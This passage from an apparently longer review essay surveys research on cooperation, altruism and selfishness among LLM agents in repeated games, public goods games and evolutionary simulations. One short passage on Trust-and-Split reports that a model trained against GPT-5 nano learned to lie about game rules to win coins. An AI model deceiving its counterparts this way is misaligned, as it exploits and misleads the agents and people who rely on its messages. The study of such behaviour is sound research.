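| Model and prompt | Cooperative agent | Its aggressive opponent | If the agent were aggressive too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.81 |
| ChatGPT-4o, refine | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.20 |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 2.08 | 2.29 | 1.65 |
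| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 2.10 | 2.18 | 1.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 2.02 | 2.24 | 1.64 |

The aggressive agent earned more than its cooperative opponent in every row, though in one row by only a hundredth of a point. But switching to aggression would have raised the cooperative agent's own earnings only with the default prompt, and would have lowered them with the other two.

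Aggressive agents also earned less than cooperative ones when playing a cooperative opponent. Two cooperative agents earned between 2.64 and 3 points each, while an aggressive agent earned at most 2.57 against a cooperative one. This happened because most of the cooperative strategies resembled tit-for-tat and retaliated, unlike an agent with a high fixed weight.

Willis and colleagues then let successful strategies spread in a population of 12. After each tournament, a copy of one agent replaced another agent picked at random, and agents with more points were more likely to be copied. This continued until only one disposition was left. In populations that began with four agents with each disposition, aggression would win a third of the time by chance, but with ChatGPT-4o's strategies it won in only 13 to 19 per cent of runs.

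When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggression won in 66 per cent of runs with the default prompt, about the rate expected by chance, and in 35 to 49 per cent with the other two prompts. Random errors helped the aggressors. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, aggression won in about 60 per cent of these runs with every prompt. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make deliberate defection harder to recognise, which weakens the case for retaliating.

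### Groups of up to 256 agents

In a large group, an agent that stops cooperating in order to punish a defector also punishes everyone else. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, extended the method to groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Their agents play one of three games for 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, each agent keeps 1 point or contributes it. Contributions double, and everyone shares them equally.
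- In the collective-risk game, each agent keeps 1 point or gives it up. Everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group gives up its point.
- In the common-pool game, each agent takes either its full share of a resource or half of it, and the rest regrows. If everyone takes a full share, nothing is left to regrow.

The agents learn only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so they cannot single out a defector.

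Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies in words and then translated them into code. The prompts described either a "collective" disposition, using words such as "prosocial" and "altruistic", or a "selfish" one, using words such as "opportunistic". They did not specify what weight to put on others' payoffs. Each model wrote 512 strategies per disposition and game, for a total of 9,216.

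The collective strategies cooperated only conditionally. Willis and colleagues tested them against every possible sequence of opponents' choices in a seven-round game with four players. In the public goods game, Claude's and GPT's collective strategies cooperated about two thirds of the time and Gemini's 39 per cent, compared with 8 to 14 per cent for the selfish strategies.

GPT's most typical collective strategy for the public goods game is to contribute in the first round and continue as long as at least half the group, including the agent itself, contributed in the previous round. In a group of 64 where the other agents never contribute, 32 agents with this strategy will contribute to the end, but 31 will stop after the first round and never resume.

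At this cut-off, contributors stop doing better than they would if nobody contributed. With 32 contributors, each gets 1 point per round, the same as when everyone free-rides, while each free-rider gets 2. The rule therefore protects the agents that use it from a lasting loss, but it also causes a sudden collapse in contributions.

The actual strategies varied more, but welfare in Claude's and GPT's groups also dropped sharply when the share of collective agents fell to around 40 per cent. When selfish agents were the majority, GPT's groups had almost the lowest possible welfare. Gemini's groups did well even when every agent was selfish, because its selfish strategies were much more likely to cooperate in the first round.

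Adding collective agents did not always raise welfare. In the collective-risk game, welfare is highest when exactly half the group cooperates, since any further contribution is wasted. Claude's groups did well with about 40 per cent collective agents, while GPT's needed 45 per cent and Gemini's 50. Above those shares, the collective agents gave up too much. In the common-pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in every mixture of four agents, but groups of 64 achieved only half of the possible welfare even when every agent had prosocial instructions.

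### Which disposition spreads

Willis and colleagues next simulated 512 users who each choose a model and a disposition for their agent. In every generation the agents play in random groups, and each user compares results with one other user. The better the other user did, the more likely the first is to copy that user's model and disposition. Occasional random changes keep every option available. After about 2,000 generations, the averages were:

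| Game | Group size | Collective agents | Welfare (0% = worst possible, 100% = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games. The 23 per cent in the collective-risk game is slightly below the 24 per cent that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. The 56 per cent in the common-pool game is weaker evidence for the collective disposition than it looks, because 84 per cent of that population used Gemini's strategies. These were split almost evenly between the two dispositions, and both managed the resource well in groups of four.

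Willis and colleagues think small groups help because some happen to consist entirely of collective agents and do much better than the rest. If half the population is collective, a collective agent in a group of four has a one in eight chance that the other three are collective too. In a group of 64, there is practically no chance that all the others are. This luck averages out when agents play more games, but raising the number from 4 to 16 per generation hardly changed the results.

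The amount an agent loses by contributing may better explain the public goods game. An agent loses half a point for each point it contributes in a group of four, but 0.97 in a group of 64. Other agents are also more likely to react to a single defector in a group of four. Gemini's typical collective strategy was roughly to contribute only if all three others had done so, and a free-rider among such agents gains little after the first round.

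Stronger selection generally reduced the collective share further. However, the simulation assumes that users copy whatever earns more and ignore everything else, such as brand loyalty or a wish to behave well. The results therefore show the direction of change under competition, but not how far or how fast real users would change.

### Altruists who never stop giving

Most of the collective agents in these simulations withdraw when others do. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* instead tested "anchoring agents" that contribute everything they have in every round. Groups of ten played a public goods game with zero, one or two anchoring agents. The other agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Some groups saw each agent's contribution, while others saw only the average.

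The anchors kept contributions up. Without them, agents initially contributed about 55 per cent of their wealth, and in the baseline condition this share fell by about 3 percentage points per round. One anchor nearly stopped the decline, and two turned it into a rise of about 1 point per round. Making individual contributions public had about the same effect as one anchor.

Exerting this influence probably reduced the anchors' own earnings, although the study left them out of its analysis. Suppose everyone has 10 tokens and the nine other agents contribute half of theirs. After one round, a single anchor has 16.5 tokens and each of the others has 21.5. If the anchor had contributed nothing, it would have 23.5. It still gains from being in the group, but less than the others do and less than it would by defecting.

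Agents also predicted the rest of the group's average contribution. With two anchors, they underestimated it by about 5 points more than without anchors and contributed about 4 points less relative to their own predictions. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* treats this as free-riding on the anchors' generosity.

Much of the effect may be arithmetic, however, because the average includes the anchors. If the seven ordinary agents among the nine others contribute 50 per cent, the two anchors raise the average to 61. An agent that still contributed 50 per cent would then be 11 points below the average without having become less generous. The result is better evidence that agents did not fully match the anchors than that the anchors made them more selfish.

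The increase did not generally carry over to new partners. After ten rounds, each agent played once with "9 new strangers" and kept only a summary of its beliefs. Agents from groups with anchors contributed no more than agents from groups without them, except that GPT-4.1 contributed more if it had played with two anchors and public contributions. Otherwise, GPT-4.1 contributed very little. Gemini remained generous regardless of its earlier group.

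*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* concludes that the anchors made the agents comply without changing their values. But an agent that had learned to value cooperation with cooperators might also withhold cooperation among strangers, so the test cannot rule out every lasting change. It does show that a few altruists do not reliably make other agents altruistic elsewhere.

### Cooperating out of habit

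A group can also fail when none of its agents has been told to be selfish. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six agents play a different collective-risk game. Each agent starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a stated probability. An equal share is 20 units per agent, or 2 per round.

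In groups of identical agents, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about 20 units each at every risk above zero, while Grok 4.20 contributed much more. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero. No prosocial weight can explain those contributions, because they helped nobody. When the prompt said that only the agent's own cash payoff mattered, contributions at zero risk fell from about 20 units to 0.3 for Claude and 1.4 for Gemini. Much of the earlier cooperation was apparently a default response to the prompt.

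The agents also adapted poorly to their partners. Qwen could not reach the target when playing with five scripted players that never contributed, but it still gave about 30 of its 40 units, more than it gave when playing with copies of itself. It gave twelve of these units after the game's history had made failure certain. Qwen ended up with less than its partners and less than if it had contributed nothing, without benefiting them, which is a waste that a selfish agent could avoid.

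Within any one group, whoever contributes less has the higher expected payoff, even if the smaller contribution makes the group miss its target, because all members face the same catastrophe. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. When a mixed group needed one more round of equal shares to reach the target, Qwen contributed nothing 92 per cent of the time, and Gemini 0.1 per cent. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

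At a risk of 90 per cent, Qwen's one missing contribution can lead to all three bad outcomes. If everyone contributes an equal share, each agent keeps 20 units. If Qwen withholds its last 2, the group misses the target, and the expected payoff falls to 2.2 units for Qwen and 2 for each Gemini agent. The Gemini agents earn less than Qwen, and less than the 4 units they could have expected by never contributing. Qwen also loses almost 18 units and finishes only 0.2 ahead of them. It skipped the last round as often when its contribution was needed as when it was not, so this looks more like a habit than a selfish calculation.

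An additional 2 units from any one Gemini agent would have prevented the failure and left that agent with 18 units instead of an expected 2. Groups that paired Qwen with Claude or Grok could make up for Qwen's missing contribution, because Claude and Grok tend to contribute more than an equal share. But generosity also encourages free-riding. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents, and every other model earned more than Grok when they shared a group.

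Huynh and colleagues also calculated which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six agents who all play together, Qwen spreads most because it earns more than its partners. At a risk of 90 per cent, the resulting groups reach the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if the model were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that forms random groups of six, Gemini spreads most at moderate and high risk, because agents also compare themselves with members of more successful groups. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurs in populations as small as seven or eight agents.

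This does not contradict the finding of Willis and colleagues that larger groups favour selfishness, because they varied the size of the group that plays together, while Huynh and colleagues varied the size of the population around it. In both studies, cooperative agents did best when small groups formed within a larger population. Even then, their advantage depended on the stakes. At a risk of 10 per cent, Qwen spread most in both populations, although its groups earned far less than they could have.

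## Caring that depends on how the other behaves

The cooperative agents that did reasonably well against selfish partners mostly did so by withdrawing their cooperation. An agent that puts a high fixed weight on its partner's payoff has no reason to withdraw. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a weight of 0.7, cooperating with a defector is worth 0 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 to the agent, and defecting is worth 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.7. The agent can threaten to retaliate, but doing so would lower its utility by 1.8, so a partner that knows its weight can ignore the threat.

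Retaliation could still be worthwhile if it restores cooperation. Mutual cooperation is worth 5.1 to this agent, which is 1.6 more than being exploited, so two rounds of restored cooperation more than make up for the loss from one round of retaliation. In an open-ended game, a patient agent therefore has a reason to retaliate if it expects its partner to respond by cooperating. If the last round is known, this reason disappears because of the backward reasoning described earlier.

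### When altruism undermines cooperation

Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruism can leave everyone worse off. Altruists are open to exploitation, and they struggle to enforce agreements because they are reluctant to punish betrayal.

Suppose two players in an open-ended game agree to cooperate, and to return permanently to the one-shot equilibrium if either cheats. Altruism makes cheating less tempting, but it also makes the punishment milder, because two altruists treat each other fairly well even after the agreement breaks down. The table shows the results for the 5, 3, 1, 0 game when both players have the same weight. The last column gives the minimum value a player must place on the next round, relative to the current one, for the agreement to hold.

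| Weight of both players | Play after the agreement breaks down | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | both defect | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | both defect | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | each cooperates 43% of the time | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | each cooperates 88% of the time | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | both cooperate | none |

Up to a weight of 1/4, the smaller temptation to defect matters more, and cooperation gets easier. Between 1/4 and 2/3, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, so the players randomise instead and the punishment deters them less. Just below 2/3, they need as much patience to sustain cooperation as selfish players do. Above 2/3, they cooperate without any threat of punishment.

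This result depends on the punishment the players choose. Players with these middle weights could instead agree that a cheater must cooperate from then on while its victim defects, which is also an equilibrium. With this punishment, the patience they need keeps falling as the weight rises, to 0.1 at a weight of 0.6.

In *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, Nakao (2008) found a similar pattern in a game where two players choose how much to give each other. The effect of altruism depends on how fast the cost of giving rises. If the cost is the square of the gift, a weight of 0.25 lowers the patience needed for the ideal gift from 0.50 to 0.44. If the cost is the fourth power of the gift, the same weight raises the patience needed from 0.25 to 0.37. Small gifts then cost almost nothing, so mildly altruistic players keep giving after a betrayal and retain 79 per cent of the payoff they had under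 the agreement. Nakao also cites studies of small loans to groups, in which closely connected borrowers were more likely to default.

*The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism* (Povey, 2012) models islanders who finish their drinks one at a time and either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. The others can punish a litterer by throwing their own bottles into the litterer's garden. Altruistic islanders are less tempted to litter but also less willing to punish, and some punishments hurt them less, such as a fine spent on their neighbours. Povey proved that too much altruism makes a litter-free island impossible, however patient the islanders are. The walk to the bin varies in length and is sometimes nearly as much trouble for the walker as the litter is for the neighbour, so islanders who give others' welfare any weight below 1 are sometimes tempted to litter, and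 only punishment could remove that temptation.

All three arguments assume the same weight for every player. The case is worse when the partner is selfish, because the agent's altruism weakens the punishment for defecting without reducing the partner's temptation to defect.

### A dislike of unequal payoffs

Inequity aversion makes defecting on a defector the agent's best choice even in a single round. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard version in 1999. For two players it is

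utility = own payoff − envy × (how far the agent is behind) − guilt × (how far it is ahead)

In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator gets 3, the same as its partner. If it defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0, which is worth 5 − 5 × guilt to the agent. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when guilt is 0.4 or more. If the partner defects, cooperating gives the agent 0 and its partner 5, which is worth −5 × envy. Defecting gives both players 1, so the agent defects on a defector at any level of envy, even zero.

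When the agent is ahead, a guilt parameter of 0.4 is equivalent to the threshold weight of 2/3. Lu and colleagues estimated high guilt and near-zero envy for GPT-4o before training, which is consistent with its record as a conditional cooperator.

When two agents both have enough guilt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so the agents can cooperate even in a known last round and each can credibly threaten to defect. As in the stag hunt, each must trust the other to cooperate. With a guilt weight of 0.5 and no envy, an agent must be at least 67 per cent sure that its partner will cooperate before it cooperates. An envy weight of 0.3 raises this threshold to 83 per cent, because being exploited then lowers the agent's utility more.

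This protection is less useful in a group. With several players, Fehr and Schmidt average the payoff gaps between an agent and each of the others. In the four-player public goods game with 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6, a guilt of 0.6 is enough to keep an agent contributing when the other three do. The agent needs a guilt of at least 0.9 if one of them free-rides, and at least 1.8 if two do, which means it would give up nearly two points to remove each point of its lead. One selfish member can therefore end contributions among three agents that would have cooperated without it.

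Envy can also lead an agent to waste points. An agent with an envy weight above 0.25 prefers 1 point each to getting 2 while its partner gets 6. Retaliation appeals to an inequity-averse agent only if it narrows the gap. Ellingsen and Johannesson's *Promises, Threats and Fairness* models investment between trading partners and finds that fair-mindedness makes promises to behave fairly more credible but threats to punish unfairness less credible.

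Wei and colleagues trained small neural networks, not LLMs, with a utility that includes both altruism and fairness. It gives a weight of 0.3 to the agent's own future rewards and 0.7 to its partner's, then combines the two in a way that penalises inequality. With the settings for their main game, the utility is 6 when both players get 6 points, but only 0.03 when the agent gets 12 and its partner gets none.

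In that game, Cleanup, two agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing and, in the harder version, fails half the time. Wei and colleagues trained ten pairs with each kind of reward:

| Reward | Pairs in which both cleaned | Apples collected per step |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Average of both players' rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
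| Inequity aversion alone | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |

In every run, agents that cared equally about both players settled into a pattern where one cleaned while the other ate. Their reward gave them no reason to object to this arrangement, although it produced fewer apples. In further runs, stronger altruism increased total cleaning, and stronger fairness spread it more evenly.

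These agents trained only with partners that had the same preference, so the experiment does not show how they would treat a selfish one. In theory, the combination gives some protection, because in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game an agent would value being exploited at 0.84 and mutual defection at 1, and so would narrowly prefer to defect against a defector. But Wei and colleagues report that their agents tended not to punish free riders, even though the game let them take 50 points from another player by giving up 1 of their own.

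### Returning the other's concern

People seem to care whether unequal payoffs result from someone behaving badly. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) describes a one-shot public goods experiment in which punishing a defector reduced the punisher's payoff as much as the defector's. Punishment could not narrow the payoff gap or change later behaviour, but 60 per cent of cooperators punished defectors.

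The economist David Levine's model of 1998 lets the weight on a partner depend on how much that partner cares about others:

weight on the partner = (a + c × a′) / (1 + c)

Here a is the agent's own altruism, a′ is its estimate of the partner's altruism, and c, between 0 and 1, is how much that estimate matters. An agent with a = 0.5 and c = 1 puts a weight of 0.5 on a partner like itself and 0.25 on a selfish one. The threshold in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game is 1/3, so the agent cooperates with the first partner and defects on the second.

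The same formula can fail in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. An agent with an a of 0.7 cooperates with a partner like itself, because its weight on that partner is above the 2/3 needed. Levine's formula can at most halve its weight on a selfish partner, to 0.35. That is still above the 1/4 needed to cooperate with a defector, so the agent cooperates and is exploited. It would retaliate only if it believed that its partner's altruism was below −0.2, meaning that the partner wanted it to lose points. A selfish partner is indifferent to the agent's points. The agent also has to find out how much its partner cares, either before they play or from the partner's moves.

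Hwang and Bowles use a similar utility but judge the other player by its contribution. The weight on the other player's payoff is a + c × b, where b runs from −1 for someone who contributes nothing to 1 for someone who contributes everything. If a is 0.2 and c is 0.5, the weight is 0.7 for a full contributor and −0.3 for a free rider. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, an agent that uses these weights and knows its partner's choice cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector. The norm against betraying cooperators that Tennant and colleagues used as a reward also depends on what the partner did, but it doesn't specify how to respond to a defector.

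More unconditional altruism can undermine this. If a rises to 0.8, the weight on a defector becomes 0.3 and the agent forgives it. In the public goods game that Hwang and Bowles analyse, members can pay to punish each other after seeing everyone's contributions. With a c of 0.5 and an a of zero, a member has to contribute half of the maximum to escape punishment. With an a of 0.2 it has to contribute only 30 per cent, and with an a of 0.5 nobody punishes. Over a middle range of altruism, members contribute just enough to avoid punishment, so contributions fall as altruism rises. Hwang and Bowles also cite some evidence that American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment, a small effect.

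### Training with an eye to the opponent's learning

A training method can produce a similar response without making the agent care about its opponent. Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on an agent's own payoff made their models greedy. Their alternative, Advantage Alignment, also rewards each agent only with its own payoff, but takes into account that the opponent is learning too.

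Both methods start from an "advantage", which measures how well a move turned out. Piche and colleagues ran groups of games with the same random setup, added up the points an agent earned from a given move onwards (counting later points somewhat less), and subtracted the average from the other games in the group. Ordinary training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment uses

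credit for a move = own advantage now + m × opponent's advantage now

where m is proportional to the sum of the agent's own advantages earlier in the same game, with more distant rounds counting less.

Suppose an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma had an advantage of −2 in the first round because its opponent defected. In the second round, with the settings Piche and colleagues used for this game, m is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × (−2) = −0.81. A move that lowers the opponent's advantage by 3 points then earns an extra credit of 2.43, so training favours retaliation. If the agent's first-round advantage had been +2, m would be +0.81 and the same move would be penalised by 2.43. The term m acts like a prosocial weight that turns negative when the game has gone badly for the agent.

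Advantage Alignment is meant to influence what the opponent learns. An opponent that gains after treating the agent well, and loses after treating it badly, will learn to treat it well. An older algorithm calculated the opponent's learning step directly, but the computation required grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for LLMs. Advantage Alignment only changes the credit for each move. If this change is too weak, the agents become greedy as before, and if it is too strong, they can raise their credit by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

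Piche and colleagues trained models to play against current and earlier versions of themselves in three games, each lasting ten rounds:

- The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the moves labelled A and B and no mention of the game's name.
- In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. Each states how many it will keep, and if the claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims.
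- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide 10 coins by the same rule after exchanging one message each. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other, so the players need to tell each other their hands.

In Trust-and-Split, the player with the losing hand gives up little by cooperating. It can claim all the coins and get 5 of them, worth 5 points, or claim none and let the other player gain another 50 points. A prosocial weight of 0.1 is enough to make it claim none. Players average 50 points per round if both always give the coins to the winning hand, but 27.5 if both always claim everything. Models under ordinary training still learned to claim everything. They told each other their hands truthfully but then ignored the information. In a single run, Piche and colleagues instead trained a model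 against a fixed copy of GPT-5 nano. The model learned to lie about which hand beats which, and GPT-5 nano accepted the lie.

Agents trained on the sum of both players' points, which is a prosocial weight of 1, were tested only in Trust-and-Split. They averaged 49.9 points with each other, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents they averaged only 17.5, while the greedy agents got 50.6. They would have averaged 27.5 by being greedy too. An agent that always gave the coins to the winning hand while its partner claimed everything would still average 25, so the greedy agents may also have gained something from misleading messages.

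The Advantage Alignment agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated with each other and lost to constant defectors only in the first round. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with each other and with the summed-reward agents but almost always defected on greedy ones. In one game, an agent claimed all 10 coins after its partner had done so out of turn, then went back to cooperating once its partner did. Piche and colleagues then froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new opponent to earn as much as possible from it. The opponent learned to cooperate, because that earned it the most. The same procedure had produced an opponent that lied when the target was GPT-5 nano.

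The method doesn't always work. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in constant defection, as did two of eight in Split No-Comm, and one run of the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. The failed runs eventually developed a numerical mismatch that degraded the models' language, so the cause may be technical. All three games have only two players, so retaliation never hurt bystanders.

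### Concern or foresight

Advantage Alignment agents most likely pursue their own long-term payoff. Their reward contains only their own points, and training uses the opponent's advantage only to influence the opponent's later actions. The formula also doesn't distinguish points gained through mutual cooperation from points gained through exploitation. An agent that has gained by defecting on a cooperator has a positive m, so training encourages it to be kind to the opponent it exploited.

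The best evidence comes from games against opponents that always cooperate. A foresighted selfish agent should defect in every round, because these opponents never retaliate, while an agent with a weight above 2/3 should keep cooperating. The Advantage Alignment agents mostly cooperated but partly exploited their opponents, which fits neither strong concern nor perfect foresight. It looks more like an imperfectly learned habit of reciprocating.

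The classic test is a game with a known last round, where a selfish player defects and one with a high enough weight cooperates. Yao and colleagues' two competing firms failed this test. Piche and colleagues report no test with an announced last round. Cooperation in one would be hard to interpret for their agents, because m still applies in the last round of training and can be largest there. Cooperating at the end of one game makes a learning opponent more likely to cooperate in the next, so an Advantage Alignment agent might cooperate in the last round without caring about its opponent at all. Defection would be clearer evidence, because it would rule out a weight above the threshold.

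Another way to separate the two motives is to change the value of future rewards. Chakraborty (2023), in *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied how quickly rewards shrink from round to round, because selfish reputation-building, altruism and a sense of duty then predict different behaviour. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand compared people's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with what they gave away in a dictator game. The two were correlated only when the repeated game had no cooperative equilibrium. Concern for others evidently affected who cooperated in those games, while self-interest was enough to explain who cooperated when cooperation was an equilibrium.

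A prompt can apparently give LLMs some foresight. In *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), five small open models played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against scripted opponents, some generous and some extortionate. The two conventional models treated both kinds alike, and Llama-3.1-8B cooperated more after being betrayed than after mutual cooperation. The reasoning models retaliated more, but their written reasoning often covered only the current round. Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. With it, the gap between the reasoning model Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with generous and extortionate opponents rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. The reminder did not change the payoffs or mention the opponent's welfare, so the increase probably came from looking further ahead.

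For someone who deploys an agent, the distinction between foresight and concern for the partner matters most when the partner cannot respond. If two agents interact repeatedly and can see what the other does, foresight produces cooperation and protects against exploitation. But only concern for the partner gives an agent a reason to work hard when nobody can observe its effort, as in the software project of Huang and colleagues, or to treat a stranger well in a single encounter.

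Concern could also develop during the game. *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002) analyses players who find defection less attractive the more they have cooperated. Such players may start out selfish, but by the last rounds they no longer want to defect. Cooperation normally fails because players expect defection in the last round and reason backward from it, but here that expectation no longer holds. Early defection remains risky because it ends the cooperation that would have changed the players' preferences. A selfish partner could still gain a few points by defecting at the end, but it would first have to cooperate for most of the game.

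## Recognising a prosocial partner

An agent that cares only about partners who care in return has to identify them. Suppose some agents in a population cooperate with each other and defect against selfish agents, in one-shot games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If they always recognise each other, they get 3 points when they meet each other and 1 when they meet a selfish agent, while selfish agents get 1 from everyone. The prosocial agents then do at least as well as the selfish ones, however rare they are. Recognition doesn't help an agent with a fixed weight of 0.7, because it cooperates even with a partner it knows to be selfish.

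Economists study this question with models in which agents act on their preferences, and the preferences whose holders earn the highest payoffs spread. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) surveys three decades of this work. A preference is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers with a different preference earn less than the residents. For LLM agents, a preference would spread because users copy the agents that earn more, as in the simulations of Willis and colleagues.

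### When partners can see each other's preferences

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that the survival of altruism depends on whether players' actions are strategic complements or strategic substitutes. Actions are complements if one player doing more makes it worthwhile for the other to do more, and substitutes if it makes the other do less. The argument requires that players can observe each other's preferences at least some of the time.

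A joint project shows how altruism can pay. Two agents choose efforts x and y, and the first gets x × (12 + y/2 − x) points. The second gets the same with x and y exchanged, so each agent's effort makes the other's more productive. The table compares selfish agents with agents that put a weight of 1/3 on their partner's payoff, when each knows the other's weight:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's effort | Agent's payoff |
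|---|---|---|---|
| selfish | selfish | 8.0 | 64.0 |
| weight of 1/3 | selfish | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| selfish | weight of 1/3 | 8.2 | 66.9 |
| weight of 1/3 | weight of 1/3 | 9.0 | 67.5 |

An altruist in a selfish population earns 64.3, slightly more than the 64 that selfish agents earn from each other. Its partner knows that the altruist will work harder, which makes the partner's effort more productive, so the partner works harder too. The partner gains more than the altruist does, but the altruist is still better off than if it were selfish. In a population of altruists, a selfish newcomer earns 66.9 while the residents earn 67.5, so selfishness does not spread.

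Visible altruism lowers the altruist's own payoff when actions are substitutes. In the market with two sellers described earlier, each selfish seller produces 4 units and earns 16. If one seller is known to put a weight of 0.5 on its rival's profit, it cuts production to 2.4 units and the rival raises its own to 4.8. The altruist then earns 11.5 and the rival 23. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Bolle and Possajennikov extended the model to games where each player's action harms the other, and found that spite can be stable there.

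In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner defects regardless of what it knows about the agent, so the agent gains nothing by revealing that it places a fixed weight on the partner's payoff.

### When preferences are hidden

If the partner in the joint project cannot see the altruist's weight and assumes the altruist is selfish too, it keeps its effort at 8. The altruist then chooses an effort of 8.7 and earns 63.6, slightly less than the 64 it would earn by being selfish, because its extra effort lowers its own payoff and the partner no longer raises its effort in return.

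Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) analysed a large population whose members meet at random, cannot see each other's preferences, and play a game with a finite number of actions. According to the summary in *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012), a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the payoffs themselves. Its members need not be selfish, but they behave as selfish players could. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. If everyone cooperated and got 3 points, a selfish newcomer that nobody recognised would get 5 in every game, and its preference would spread.

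### When like meets like

Alger and Weibull also assume that preferences are hidden, but not that players meet at random. Relatives, neighbours and people who share a religion meet each other more often than they would by chance, and they often have similar values. The "index of assortativity" measures this as the probability that a very rare type meets its own kind. It is 0 if everyone meets at random and 1 if each type meets only itself. Players know how common each type is and how matching works, but not their partner's type.

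Alger and Weibull proved that homo moralis, the Kantian type whose degree of morality is k, is stable against every type that behaves differently if k equals the index and homo moralis has a unique best choice in equilibrium.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 shows why. Selfish residents get 1 point from each other. If the index is 0.5, a rare cooperator meets another cooperator half the time and averages 1.5 points. In a population of cooperators, everyone gets 3 points, while a rare defector gets 4 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 2.5. Cooperators score higher in both cases whenever the index is above 1/3, even though nobody recognises anyone. The threshold for k and for w in this game is also 1/3.

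Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, dispute the suggestion that morality beats ordinary altruism. They point out that the theorem behind it counts homo moralis as stable even in games where it has no equilibrium, so there are no payoffs to compare. They address this by letting players randomise in one of two ways. In the first, homo moralis can behave differently from an altruist, but altruists then earn more and take over. In the second, every equilibrium among homo moralis players is also an equilibrium among altruists. A prosocial weight may survive at least as well as a Kantian preference if similar agents meet often enough.

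LLM agents may well interact with similar agents, because many of them run on the same few models. But two owners can give the same model opposite instructions, so agents that share a model may not behave alike.

### Telling agents how similar they are

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave LLM agents a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the prompt, they described the score as a measure of how similarly the two agents reason about the same strategic problem, told each agent to maximise its own points, and said that the other agent saw the same information.

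Even a selfish agent may have a reason to cooperate if its partner usually reaches the same decision, because choosing to cooperate is then evidence that the partner will cooperate too. This reasoning holds under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, since the agent's choice does not affect what the partner does.

Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability s. Otherwise it decides independently and cooperates with probability q. The agent's expected payoffs are

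cooperating: 2s + (1 − s) × 2q

defecting: s + (1 − s) × (1 + 2q)

The expected payoff from cooperating minus that from defecting is 2s − 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50 per cent. The partner's independent behaviour, q, does not affect this difference because defecting gains 1 point whether the partner cooperates or defects.

Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium on the same principle. Suppose both agents plan to cooperate. An agent that considers defecting expects its partner to switch too with probability s, which gives it P, and otherwise to go on cooperating, which gives it T. Cooperation is stable when

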